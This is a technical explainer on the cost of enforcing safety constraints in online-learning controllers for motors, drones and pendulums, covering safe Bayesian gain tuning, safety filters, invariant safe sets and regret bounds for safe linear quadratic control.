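# The cost of safety in online-learning controllers: adaptation speed and final tracking error

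## Controllers that learn while running, and what it means to keep them safe

An online-learning controller is a program that keeps adjusting how it controls a machine, using data from the machine as it runs. Such controllers are typically used in drones, motor drives and robot arms, because their loads, friction and surroundings rarely match what the designer assumed. To learn, the controller must try actions whose outcomes are unknown, and some of these would shake a motor to pieces or fly a drone into a wall. A safe learner is an online learner that must satisfy its safety constraints throughout learning, not only afterward. An unconstrained learner is the same learner without the enforcement, and comparing the two shows how much longer the safe one takes to become accurate and how much less accurate it is at the end. Researchers commonly expect the safe learner to be slower or less accurate,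 but some experiments have found that it is neither.

### A motor axis and its feedback loop

One machine can illustrate most of the ideas: the rotary motor axis used in the experiments of *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021). Semiconductor plants use such axes for positioning. A reference signal gives the angle the axis should have at each instant, and this angle keeps changing. An encoder on the motor measures the actual angle. The controller computes a torque from the difference between the two angles, which is called the tracking error. The torque moves the axis, the encoder measures the new angle, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop.

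This controller has three nested loops. The outer loop multiplies the position error by a number, the position gain, to get a target speed. The middle loop turns the speed error into a torque command using two more numbers, a velocity gain and a time constant. The innermost loop regulates the motor current, and König and colleagues did not change it. So three numbers largely determine how the axis behaves. With low gains, the axis is sluggish and trails behind its target. Raising the gains makes it react harder, until the controller's own corrections make it vibrate.

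The team scored each setting by the average size of the tracking error over a movement, and capped both the strongest vibration in a fixed frequency band of the torque signal and the largest single tracking error. Accuracy and the vibration limit conflict here. In the 2021 simulations, the best position gain was 50, the top of the search range, compared with 15 for the cautious setting where the search began.

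### Three things a learner can change

In offline learning, data collection and learning usually happen separately from the controller's operation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reserves "online learning" for updates to models or policies during operation. Online learners differ considerably in what they update and how often.

The most modest kind adjusts **a few gains between trials**. The machine performs its task once with fixed gains, then the learner scores the result and picks gains for the next trial. The usual method is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that did this on hardware, and stresses that the method needs only a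 way to measure performance and some adjustable parameters that affect it. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) tunes two parameters on a Furuta pendulum (a pendulum on a motorised rotating arm) in 20 trials, starting from a single setting known to be safe. The gains change slowly compared with the controller's sampling rate. On the linear motor axis in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (König, Krishnadas and colleagues, 2024), the controller samples 20,000 times a second and a trial takes about 2.4 seconds of movement, so the gains stay fixed for about 48,000 control steps.

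**An adaptive law** estimates a few unknown numbers in the designer's equations for a machine, such as the load's inertia or a friction coefficient. It corrects these estimates at every time step using the new measurement, and the controller uses them immediately. The design can come with a proof of stability. But Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that the estimates need not converge to the true values, and that the method typically covers only the uncertainties the designer put into the equations.

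**Reinforcement learning** can change the whole policy, the rule that assigns an action to every state of the machine. The learner acts, receives a numerical reward at each step, and shifts the policy, often a neural network, towards behaviour that brings more total reward. According to the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, the versions that build no model of the machine need little prior knowledge but a great deal of data, and they have no built-in guarantees. Training on a physical machine is still possible. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote-controlled race car that was trained on hardware to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a cautious policy made in a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the starting policy and stayed within its safety budget while learning.

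### What a constraint limits, and how firmly

The rotary axis has a torque limit of 3.48 newton-metres and a speed limit of 50 revolutions per minute. Torque is an input, a quantity the controller commands, so software can cap any command above the limit before it reaches the motor. Speed is part of the machine's state. The controller can influence it only through torque and must act before the speed reaches its limit, so state constraints are harder to enforce than input constraints.

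Constraints on controller settings are even less direct, because nobody can tell from three gains whether an axis will vibrate. According to *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026), many candidate gains lead to instability, violent overshoot or a motor stuck at its maximum output. Interpolating between permitted gains can also produce unsafe ones. In their 2024 hardware experiments on the linear axis, König and colleagues included a comparison method that interpolated between the best permitted gains for a grid of step lengths, including 5 and 10 millimetres. At a 6-millimetre step, the axis became unstable and tripped its emergency stop. They write that even one run with excessive vibration is unacceptable in continuous production.

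Constraints differ in how firmly they hold as well as in what they limit. A constraint can be written as a number c that must not exceed zero, such as the measured vibration minus the limit. An absolute guarantee means that c ≤ 0 at every step, in every case the assumptions allow. A high-probability guarantee is weaker, requiring that Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p for some stated p, such as 0.99. An average guarantee caps only the expected total of a safety cost over a run at some budget d. Brunke and colleagues put average guarantees in the lowest of their three levels of safety, together with methods that only penalize violations.

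The strength of a high-probability safety claim depends on what the probability covers. If each trial has a 0.99 probability of being safe and the trials are independent, a series of 100 has only about a 37% chance of finishing without a violation. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive a stronger guarantee, in which the high probability covers the whole of learning.

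A guarantee about average cost permits more than an absolute one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) argues that a budget on expected cost still allows rare catastrophes on individual runs, and requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. The method behind the race car combines an average guarantee with a probabilistic one, so that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. A learner with such a budget can experiment in ways an absolute guarantee would rule out, so a figure for "the cost of safety" means little unless the guarantee is specified. All of these guarantees rest on assumptions about the machine, a dependence that *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) treats as a fundamental limitation of any safety analysis that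 uses a model.

### Within the limits and already lost

Suppose a carriage on a linear axis runs towards a hard end stop at 0.9 metres per second and can brake at 20 metres per second squared. These are the top speed and acceleration of the reference movements in the 2024 experiments. At speed v and braking a, the carriage needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is about 20 millimetres, or more if the braking force takes time to build up. If it is still moving at that speed 10 millimetres from the stop, it has not yet broken any limit, but no controller can prevent it from crashing.

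So checking the limits at the present moment is not enough. Here, a set of states is invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the machine inside the set, so the machine can stay there indefinitely. An invariant safe set is an invariant set that contains no forbidden states. For the carriage, it is all combinations of speed v and remaining distance d with v² ≤ 2ad. The largest invariant safe set gives a learner as much freedom as it can have without risking a failure. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) lets the learner do anything in the interior of the set and switches to a known safe action at the boundary. A safety filter can apply this rule by checking each proposed action and replacing it if it could lead to a violation.

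That works if the designer knows how hard the carriage can brake. If the payload varies and the designer can guarantee a deceleration of only 15 metres per second squared, they must plan for a stopping distance of 27 millimetres, of which the extra 7 millimetres are a safety margin. This shrinks the safe set, and Akametalu and colleagues note that sufficiently cautious assumptions can leave it empty.

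When gains change only between trials, each trial has to be safe as a whole, rather than each instant of a continuing motion. After a bad trial the learner can return to its starting gains, provided the machine is undamaged. However, which gains are safe can change with the operating conditions. In one of their 2021 simulations, König and colleagues doubled the inertia of the load, and aggressive gains that would have shaken the lighter axis became safe. When they restored the original load, a version of the algorithm with no information about the load kept using settings from the heavy-load period and broke both constraints several times. With a measurement of the load as an extra input there were no violations, and the 2024 version for the linear axis also takes the payload as an input. A safe set is therefore the set of states, actions or settings currently treated as safe, and it can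 include some that are unsafe.

### Slower, less accurate, or neither

Adaptation speed is the time, or the number of trials, that a learner needs to reach a stated tracking error, at the start or after conditions change. For example, in hardware experiments in 2021, König and colleagues wrapped elastic bands around the rotary axis to raise its friction. The tracking error rose, and the learner brought it back close to its former value within 10 trials. On the linear axis in 2024, after three changes of payload, the search for new gains finished almost at once. Final tracking error is the error over a stated window after learning has levelled off.

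A safe learner can lose on one of these and not on the other. In ten simulated runs from the 2021 work, the safe method needed a median of 35.5 trials to find its best gains and a rival needed 18. Both ended at the same average error, 1.25 thousandths of a degree. The rival had broken a limit in 27.8% of its trials on the way. (It was not a fully unconstrained learner, since it too modelled the limits, but it could still test settings that broke them.)

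Regret is a single number for the total performance lost during learning, compared with a stated reference controller. If the reference achieves an error of 1.25 and four successive trials give errors of 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, the regret is 2.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 3.75. Wendl and colleagues use as their reference the best policy satisfying the constraint that could be computed with full knowledge of the machine. They criticise earlier methods whose guarantees cover only the final policy, because performance during learning can still be arbitrarily poor. However, slow learning and a poor final result can produce the same regret, because a learner that settles slightly short of the reference adds a little regret with every further trial.

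Safety constraints can slow learning partly by making the data less informative. The most informative trial may be unsafe to run, and the learner may need several harmless trials to establish that a promising setting is safe. Akametalu and colleagues warned that a reinforcement learner may converge extremely slowly if the safety controller keeps overriding the learner's actions. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) repeats the concern as a reason for imposing constraints only after training. These arguments are based on mechanism, not on measurements of the slowdown.

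The safety margin also causes tracking error. A carriage that must start braking 27 millimetres before the stop, when 20 would be enough, falls behind a reference that brakes later. Part of this error may be temporary. If later data show that deceleration under braking never drops below 18 metres per second squared, the carriage can start braking 22.5 millimetres before the stop.

Finally, Wendl and colleagues point out that the best policy within the safety limit may not be among those the learner can initially verify as safe. The learner then has to expand the verified set by gathering data, sometimes in regions where it predicts low reward, and this takes time. If the expansion stalls, the final error stays higher than necessary, although the final error can also be higher because the most accurate setting violates the limit.

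There are also reasons to expect safety constraints to speed up learning. Brunke and colleagues give two reasons for safety during learning, to avoid costly hardware failures and to "improve convergence". A crash on a physical machine stops the learning until someone repairs or resets it. Even where crashes do no damage, time spent in regions that no acceptable controller would visit may be wasted. Oh and colleagues tested safety filters in simulation, with five repetitions per method. In one task, a car earned reward for circling fast near a boundary line inside a square wall. It learned in substantially fewer steps with their strictest filter than with the same algorithm unfiltered, and reached a higher final reward. (The unfiltered version ended an episode at every violation, so it had some incentive to avoid the wall.) They think it plausible that chasing speed near the line repeatedly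 drives an unfiltered learner into the wall, but they did not test this explanation separately. On a second task, where the car had to reach a goal and the direct route often missed the obstacles anyway, the filter had less to prevent and learning sped up less.

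## Choosing what to compare the safe learner with

The filtered car outscored the same car without the filter, so by that comparison its cost of safety was negative. Compared with the best possible driving that never touches the wall, its cost could not have been below zero. Both comparisons are legitimate, so a "cost of safety" has a definite meaning only with a stated baseline. In one drone study, changing the baseline reverses the sign of the cost.

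### Four levels of performance

Four levels of tracking error are enough to locate a safe learner's result:

- The unconstrained optimum, E_free, is the lowest error the machine can achieve when no safety constraint applies. Physical limits, such as the largest torque the motor can produce, still apply.
- The constrained optimum, E_con, is the lowest error possible within the constraints for someone who knows the machine exactly.
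- The reachable optimum, E_reach, is the lowest error a safe learner can find from its starting point without risking a violation.
- The final error, E_end, is what the learner delivers once learning has levelled off.

The gap between the last and the first is a sum of three differences:

E_end − E_free = (E_con − E_free) + (E_reach − E_con) + (E_end − E_reach)

The equation holds because the intermediate levels cancel. It is useful because each difference has its own cause. The constraint gap, E_con − E_free, is the error added by the constraint itself. The exploration gap, E_reach − E_con, is the error added because the learner cannot explore everything safely. The learning gap, E_end − E_reach, is the error added by unfinished learning and any safety margin the learner still keeps.

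Apart from measurement noise, none of the three can be negative. But experimenters usually subtract the final error of an unconstrained learner instead. That learner has not finished learning either, and its error may settle well above E_free. It may even settle above the safe learner's error, which makes the difference negative.

Theoretical claims also depend on the comparison chosen. Oh and colleagues prove that safety filtering need not reduce final performance relative to the constrained optimum, the best policy that never fails. The proof assumes a perfect filter, one that replaces an action only if it would take the machine out of the largest invariant safe set. With such a filter, any policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy when run through the same filter. Because the filter lets the learner try everything that is safe, limits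 on exploration cause no loss by assumption, but the safety constraint itself can still reduce performance by any amount. Most filters have to estimate the safe set and may forbid some safe actions, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

### A sinusoid with its peaks cut off

Suppose a machine should follow the reference sin θ, which swings between −1 and 1, but its position must stay between −c and c, with c below 1. Assume that it follows the reference perfectly wherever it may and waits at the limit otherwise. No permitted motion has a smaller error, because at every instant the machine is as close to the reference as the limit allows. (A real carriage would do slightly worse, since it cannot stop instantly on reaching the limit.)

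The error is zero except near the peaks, where it is sin θ − c in size. Each cycle contains four identical stretches like the one from θ = arcsin c to θ = π/2, so the mean squared error over a cycle of length 2π is

E² = (2/π) ∫ (sin θ − c)² dθ, from arcsin c to π/2

= [(1 + 2c²) arccos c − 3c√(1 − c²)] / π

For c = 0.95 this gives E² ≈ 0.000269, a root-mean-square error of about 0.016. The unconstrained optimum has zero error, so the constraint accounts for all of the 0.016. If the learner keeps a safety margin of 0.05 and treats 0.90 as its limit, the error rises to about 0.039. The additional 0.023 is the learning gap. Limits on exploration add no error, because nothing stops the learner from gradually approaching 0.95 as its knowledge improves.

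A margin can therefore add more tracking error than the constraint it protects. For small cuts, the root-mean-square error grows roughly as (1 − c) to the power 1.25, because a lower limit makes the error at the peak both larger and longer-lasting. The machine stays at its limit for 20% of the cycle when c is 0.95 and for 29% when c is 0.90. Doubling the cut multiplies the root-mean-square error by about 2.4 but the largest error only by 2, so the margin's share of the error depends on which measure the experimenter reports.

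### What more data can remove

If later data let the learner reduce its margin from 0.05 to 0.02, the error falls from 0.039 to 0.025. Reducing it below 0.016 would require a change in the constraint, the task or the machine, however much data the learner has.

Whether data can shrink a margin depends on what the margin is for. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies a machine with a single position x and a single control u. The next position is ax + bu + w, where a and b are unknown constants and w is random noise. Even someone who knows a and b must aim short of the limit, because the noise may carry the machine further. To keep the probability of any violation over T steps below δ, it is enough to aim inside each limit by the distance that the noise exceeds with probability δ/(2T). With Gaussian noise, 1,000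 steps and a 1% risk, that distance is about 4.4 standard deviations. The learner needs a further margin because its estimates of a and b are uncertain, and it picks controls that would be safe for every plausible pair of values. More data shrink this second margin but not the noise margin, which belongs in the constraint price because even someone who knows a and b needs it. In the sinusoid example, more data can recover the 0.023 only if the margin covered the learner's ignorance of the machine.

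The loss from restricted exploration is harder to reduce by collecting data, as gain tuning shows. Many safe tuning methods assume that the headroom g, the distance between the measured quantity and its limit, changes by at most a known amount L per unit of gain. A learner that can determine headroom to an accuracy ε can then accept every setting within (g − ε)/L of a tested setting with headroom g. It tests some of those and repeats the process until no new settings qualify. The settings it can accept this way form the reachable set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the idea to robots, proves that the learner ends close to the best setting in that set. The guarantee in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) is also limited to the reachable set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines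 reachability through a statistical model of the constraint, but its target is still the best setting the learner can safely reach from its starting point.

Suppose the learner starts at a gain of 15, gains between 25 and 30 make the axis vibrate too much, and gains above 30 are safe again. The learner stops just short of 25 however many trials it runs, even if the best gain is 40. More measurements can reduce ε and so make a narrow range of settings near the edge available, but this may take many measurements. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) gives a bound for a related method in which halving ε at least quadruples the number of measurements that may be necessary.

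Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, encountered this situation while tuning two gains on a physical Furuta pendulum. SafeOpt, a standard method of the kind just described, stayed in the safe region where it started. Their method, also called GoSafe, used 100 further trials to learn from which states a backup controller could rescue the pendulum. It then tried gains from anywhere in the range and switched to the backup whenever the pendulum came too close to the edge of the set of states known to be recoverable. It eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better optimum, and the pole never fell. SafeOpt's limited exploration therefore left it with a slightly worse result, which GoSafe improved on but adapted more slowly.

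They also ran a method that was allowed to fail. It found an optimum similar to GoSafe's after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. This suggests that GoSafe had come close to the constrained optimum, at least within those two gains. It is weaker evidence of how much safety slowed the search, because the team also gave the failing method a tenfold longer length scale, which governs how far it generalises from one trial to others.

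A backup controller works by changing what the learner can reach, and a learned simulator can do the same. Wendl and colleagues' learner tries potentially unsafe behaviour only in simulated runs of its learned model. On the machine, it keeps a running total of the safety cost and switches to the cautious starting policy when the budget requires it.

Missing part of the safe set does not always matter. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) gives a numerical example in which the learner's estimate of the safe set was 43% too small, but its policy differed from the optimal one by only 2% on average and 10% at most. (The learner could fail and start again during training, so this was not safe learning in the full sense.) Most of what the learner left out was evidently of little use for the task. The size of the safe set a learner finds is therefore a poor measure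 of how much performance it loses through limited exploration.

### The class the reference comes from

The constrained optimum, the best performance possible under the constraints, depends on which controllers are considered. For the rotary motor axis tuned through three gains, the optimum among all controllers of any form may be better than the optimum among settings of those gains. A learner that finds the best three gains may therefore still perform much worse than the best controller of any form, even though it has no gap left to close among settings of the gains.

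Theorists face the same choice when they define regret. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) compares its learner with the best safe linear controller for a known machine. A linear controller here pushes the machine back towards its target in proportion to its distance from it (u = −Kx). Schiffer and Janson later argued that this is a weak standard, and that the best safe linear controller "can be far worse" than the best safe controller overall.

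One reason is that a linear controller has only the number K to adjust, so it cannot treat the two sides differently, as a good controller should when the machine may stray much further to the right than to the left. The other reason is that the controller must be safe at every position the noise could produce. Under a linear controller, the expected next position is (a − bK)x. If the noise has no upper bound, x can be arbitrarily large, and the expected next position always stays within the limits only if a − bK = 0. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) points out in its second part that this leaves only one safe linear controller, K = a/b, which is meant to cancel the whole deviation in a single step.

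The alternative is a truncated linear controller, which applies −Kx as long as the expected next position is within the limits, and otherwise applies the control that puts that position exactly on the limit. Every safe linear controller is also in this class, so the best truncated controller is at least as good as the best safe linear one.

The two references can have very different costs. Suppose a = b = 1, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the cost per step is x² + 10u², and the expected next position must stay between −5 and 5. The only safe linear controller has K = 1 and an average cost of 11 per step. A truncated controller with K = 0.27 has an average cost of about 3.7, and it almost never has to truncate. If a learner settles at a cost of 5, its cost is 55% lower than that of the best safe linear controller and 35% higher than that of the truncated one.

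The cost in this example includes control effort as well as position error. The ranking reverses if only position error is counted. The linear controller then has a root-mean-square error of 1.0 and the truncated one about 1.5, because the linear controller corrects every deviation immediately, though it uses more effort to do so. A theoretical result about cost therefore may not hold for tracking error.

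A learner can beat its baseline when the reference class is weak, which is impossible when the baseline is the true constrained optimum. Schiffer and Janson obtain their results for truncated controllers on systems with one position and one control. Li and colleagues also cover larger systems and limits on the control, but they assume bounded noise. According to the 2024 paper, it is still an open question whether a learner can achieve comparable regret against the best of all safe controllers.

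### Questions to ask of a published comparison

What a comparison can show depends on whether the baseline may violate the constraint only during trials or also with its final controller. Turchetta and colleagues note that some Bayesian optimization methods look for a safe final setting but permit unsafe trials on the way. The rival method in the rotary-axis simulations and the failing method on the pendulum were both of this kind. Such a baseline aims at the constrained optimum, as the safe learner does, so the comparison can show performance lost through cautious exploration or incomplete learning, but not through the constraint itself. On the rotary axis, the two methods ended at the same error, which is evidence that cautious trials did not reduce final accuracy but doesn't show how much accuracy was lost to the vibration limit. Measuring that loss requires a baseline whose final controller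 may also break the limit.

The safe learner and the one it is compared with may share a limit but differ in how strictly they must respect it. Vignola and colleagues guarantee that the constraint holds on average, and their experiments check this over a finite number of separate evaluation runs. With a budget of 1, nineteen runs at zero cost and one at 20 would pass. A learner that must keep every run below 1 has fewer policies to choose from, and the best of them may perform worse. Oh and colleagues note that an infinite budget gives the unconstrained problem and a budget of zero gives the problem they study. The performance lost to the constraint therefore depends on the budget as well as the limit.

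Some mismatches between the learner and the reference controller are harmless. Schiffer and Janson require the reference to be safe with certainty but the learner only with high probability, because unbounded noise leaves some uncertainty in anything inferred from data. They call this "slightly unfair" and argue that allowing the reference the same small probability of being unsafe would barely change its cost.

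**Was the optimum near the boundary?** In the sinusoid example, a margin of 0.05 adds 0.023 to the error when the limit is 0.95. When the limit is 1.05, the same margin adds no error because the reference never goes beyond 1. In the 2019 simulations of safe tuning by Turchetta and colleagues, the quantity to maximise and the safety headroom were the same function. This design made the best setting also the one furthest from a violation, so the constraint did not reduce the best achievable performance. The simulations were a reasonable way to test how efficiently a method explores, but they cannot show how much accuracy a constraint takes away.

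Readers can often tell whether the limit itself worsens performance from the unconstrained controller's behaviour. If the best unconstrained controller never breaks the limit, the limit causes no loss of performance. The safe learner's record is less reliable, because a safety margin can hold the learner at 0.90 so that it never reaches a limit of 0.95, however much that limit worsens its performance.

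## Estimating the cost from theory

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret, the total performance a learner loses relative to a reference controller, as a function of the number of control steps T. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero and the learner ends up performing as well as the reference. The growth rate is then a rough measure of adaptation speed. For the most-studied model of a machine, the best proven rate in 2021 was worse for safe learners than for unconstrained ones, but by 2026 the two rates matched under some definitions of safety. For other problems, theorists have proved that safety must slow learning down or even prevent it.

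### The linear quadratic regulator

The model is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the problem of holding a machine near a fixed point despite disturbances. Li and colleagues give the example of a drone that hovers near a target in the wind while using as little battery as possible. A list of numbers x_t, the state, describes how far the drone is from where it should be at step t, and u_t lists the commands to its motors. The next state is

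x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t

where the matrices A and B describe the machine and w_t is a random disturbance such as a gust. Each step costs

x_tᵀQx_t + u_tᵀRu_t

which is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort, with weights Q and R that the designer picks. For a machine with one position and one control, this is just qx² + ru².

If A and B are known and there are no constraints, a formula gives the best controller, which has the linear form u = −Kx. The learner does not know A and B and has to estimate them while the drone is flying. A safety constraint has the form αᵀx_t ≤ β, for example that the drone must never sink more than a metre below its target. The regret after T steps is the total cost so far minus T times the average cost of the reference controller, which knows A and B and obeys the same constraint. (The class of reference controller differs between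 the results below.)

### What the rates mean in steps

Without constraints, the best possible regret grows at about √T. Several algorithms achieve this, and Schiffer and Janson cite a 2024 proof by Ziemann and Sandberg that no algorithm can do better in general. The safe algorithm that Li and colleagues published in 2021 has a bound of about T^(2/3). Both rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With every constant set to 1, they compare as follows:

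| Steps T | Total regret at √T | Average per step | Total regret at T^(2/3) | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 464 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 215,000 | 0.002 |

Reducing the average excess to 0.01 takes 10,000 steps at the faster rate and a million at the slower one. For a drone with 100 control steps per second, that is 100 seconds versus nearly three hours. On the linear motor axis described earlier, which runs at 20,000 steps per second, it is half a second versus 50 seconds, a difference few users would notice. The average excess goes to zero at both rates, so neither rate implies a permanent loss relative to the reference.

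A rough calculation shows where the two rates come from. Suppose the learner explores for E steps, each at a fixed extra cost, and learns A and B to an accuracy of about 1/√E. Without constraints, the cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so an estimation error of e adds only about e² to the cost of each later step, which here is 1/E. The total extra cost over T steps is then about E + T/E, which is smallest at E = √T. In a million steps, the learner explores for 1,000 and then loses about 0.001 per step.

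A safe learner also has to keep a safety margin proportional to e. If the constrained optimum lies on the limit, the cost still slopes there, so the margin adds a cost proportional to e instead of e². The total becomes E + T/√E, and the best E is about T^(2/3). Over a million steps, the learner now explores for about 10,000 steps and then loses about 0.01 per step. Li and colleagues use a schedule of this kind, with episodes that each last about twice as long as the one before. In an episode of length L, their learner adds random exploratory commands for only the first L^(2/3) steps. If it never stopped adding them, its margin would have to cover the random commands as well as its uncertainty, and by their formulas the best achievable bound would be about T^(3/4), or 32,000 after a million steps.

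These results did not show that safety necessarily worsens performance. T^(2/3) was the best guarantee from one proof for one algorithm, and Li and colleagues called for lower bounds to settle the question.

### Tight limits and loose ones

In 2025, Schiffer and Janson lowered the bound to about √T for machines with one position and one control. The constraint keeps the expected next position, ax + bu, between two limits. They argue that a limit either affects the machine too rarely to matter much or affects it often enough to speed up learning.

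The learner begins with about √T exploratory steps, using a starting controller known to be safe. It then checks whether the best unconstrained controller would exceed the position limit. Suppose the expected position may not exceed 5, and this controller moves the machine from x to an expected position of 0.73x. The controller then needs correcting only when x is above 6.85. The limit is irrelevant if the noise never exceeds 1.5, because the machine never gets beyond 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, but noise of up to 4 can take the machine to 5 + 4 = 9, where the controller does need correcting.

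When the limit is loose, the learner keeps the unconstrained controller and corrects it where necessary. Schiffer and Janson show that over T steps, each step needs a correction with probability at most about T^(−1/4), and each correction adds about T^(−1/4) to the total cost. In a million steps, at most about 3% need a correction, and each adds about 0.03, so the total added cost is at most about 1,000, or √T.

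When the limit is tight, the corrections that enforce it also help the learner identify the machine. A learner that always uses u = −0.5x cannot distinguish a machine with a = b = 1 from one with a = 1.2 and b = 1.4, because both move to an expected position of 0.5x. Unconstrained learners resolve this by adding random commands, which increase the loss. Suppose instead that the expected position may not exceed 3 and the machine is at 8. The usual command of −4 would take either machine to 4, so the learner has to use −5, which takes the first machine to 3 and the second to 2.6. The learner can now distinguish them without adding random commands. If this happens on a constant fraction of steps, the estimation error after t steps falls as 1/√t. The loss per step is still proportional to the error, but the total over T steps is now only about 2√T.

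"A constant fraction" can be very small, however. In the earlier example of a truncated controller with K = 0.27, the theory treats the limit as tight because the noise is unbounded, but the controller reaches the limit on only about three steps in a million. The faster learning would eventually appear, but not within any run an engineer is likely to carry out.

### Scaling back an optimistic policy

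The cost is harder to estimate for machines with several positions and controls. A drone pushed sideways by a gust must tilt before it can return, so it may be unable to get back within its limits in one step. Schiffer and Janson say this is why safety has no clear definition in higher dimensions when the noise is unbounded.

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, instead use a chance constraint, which requires the probability of being within the limit to be at least 1 − δ at every step. They prove regret of about √T in any number of dimensions when the noise is Gaussian.

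A chance constraint is convenient because, for a Gaussian deviation with mean zero, the variance alone determines how often it crosses a given limit. If a drone may drift more than 5 centimetres to the right on at most 1% of steps, the standard deviation of its sideways position can be at most 5/2.33 = 2.15 centimetres, so its variance can be at most 4.62 square centimetres. The learner can therefore plan in terms of variances and enforce the safety constraint as an upper limit on them.

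The learner starts with a controller known to satisfy the constraint with a margin. It uses its data to work out which values of A and B are still plausible, then finds the lowest-cost set of variances that any plausible machine could produce within the cap. The real machine is very probably one of the plausible ones, so the cost of this optimistic target is essentially no higher than that of the reference. But the target may not be safe, since the real machine may be less favourable than the one on which the target is based.

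To make the target safe, the learner blends it with the variances of the starting controller, giving the target the largest weight φ that keeps the blend within the cap after adding an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose the cap is 4.62, the target has a variance of 4.6 with an allowance of 0.5, and the starting controller has a variance of 2 with an allowance of 0.1. The totals are 5.1 and 2.1, so the blend must satisfy 2.1 + 3φ ≤ 4.62, which gives φ = 0.84. If more data reduce both allowances to a fifth of their size, φ rises to 0.97.

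The constraint applies at every step, so the learner needs two further precautions. It moves to each new blend gradually, because variances take time to settle after the controller changes. It also recalculates the target only when a measure of the information in its data has doubled, which keeps the number of changes small. Regret stays near √T because the learner scales back only in proportion to its uncertainty about the motions it is using, and using them reduces that uncertainty.

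The constraint here is weaker than the one in the 2021 result. A 1% chance constraint allows an average of 10,000 violations in a million steps, whereas Li and colleagues' learner will, with high probability, have none. For constraints that must hold under every possible disturbance, the best rate that Hutchinson and colleagues report in several dimensions is still T^(2/3). It is unknown whether stricter safety makes this rate unavoidable or the existing proofs are too weak to establish a better one.

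### The price of locating a limit

In some problems, safety provably has a cost. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies how many trials it takes to find the best of several options. Its example is testing several drugs that each work better at higher doses but become unsafe above some unknown dose. An engineer has a similar problem when comparing two controller designs that are each more accurate at higher gain until they start to vibrate.

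At dose a, option i has an average effect of aθ_i and an average side effect of aμ_i, which may not exceed γ. Its best safe effect is therefore γθ_i/μ_i. Let Δ_i be the amount by which this falls short of the best option's, and let an asterisk mark the best option. If the noise has variance 1 and the learner may pick the wrong option with probability δ, then the expected number of trials is at least

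(2/3) ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + θ_*²/μ_*² + θ_i²/μ_i²)/Δ_i²

where the sum runs over the inferior options. The 1 in the numerator is the usual cost of telling two noisy options apart. The other two terms are the cost of finding out where the safety thresholds are.

These terms can make up most of the bound. For two options with θ/μ equal to 2 and 1.8, a side-effect limit of 1 and δ = 0.05, the usual term alone gives 35 trials, while the full bound gives 291. With ratios of 0.2 and 0.18 and a limit of 10, the gap between the options' best safe effects is the same, but the full bound is 38. The ratio θ/μ is the effect gained per unit of side effect, so when it is high, a small error in the threshold causes a large error in the best safe effect.

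The bound holds even for a learner allowed to use every safe dose from the start. The additional trials therefore come from not knowing where the limit is, and a learner that must also verify each dose before using it needs at least as many. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that verifies each dose and nearly matches the bound when every option's maximum dose is unsafe. The remaining terms depend on the starting doses and γ, but not on how close the options are. So when two options are very close, working up cautiously from a low dose adds at most a constant factor to the number of trials.

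*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) allows unsafe trials and requires only the final choice to be safe, within a small tolerance. The learner still uses some trials to learn about safety, but it can often avoid the difficult measurements. It quickly rejects an option that performs almost as well as the best but is far over the safety limit, because the violation is obvious. It also quickly rejects one that is barely over the limit but performs badly, because its safety no longer matters. The options that need the most trials are close to both the best performance and the safety limit.

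### When safe actions reveal nothing

Suppose a motor has two settings. Setting A is known to be safe and costs 2 per step. Setting B costs only 1 but may break the vibration limit, and the vibration under A is the same whether or not B is safe. A learner that must be safe with high probability in both cases can never try B. If B is in fact safe, regret grows by 1 per step and reaches a million after a million steps, compared with 1,000 at the √T rate. This happens even if the learner knows B's cost exactly.

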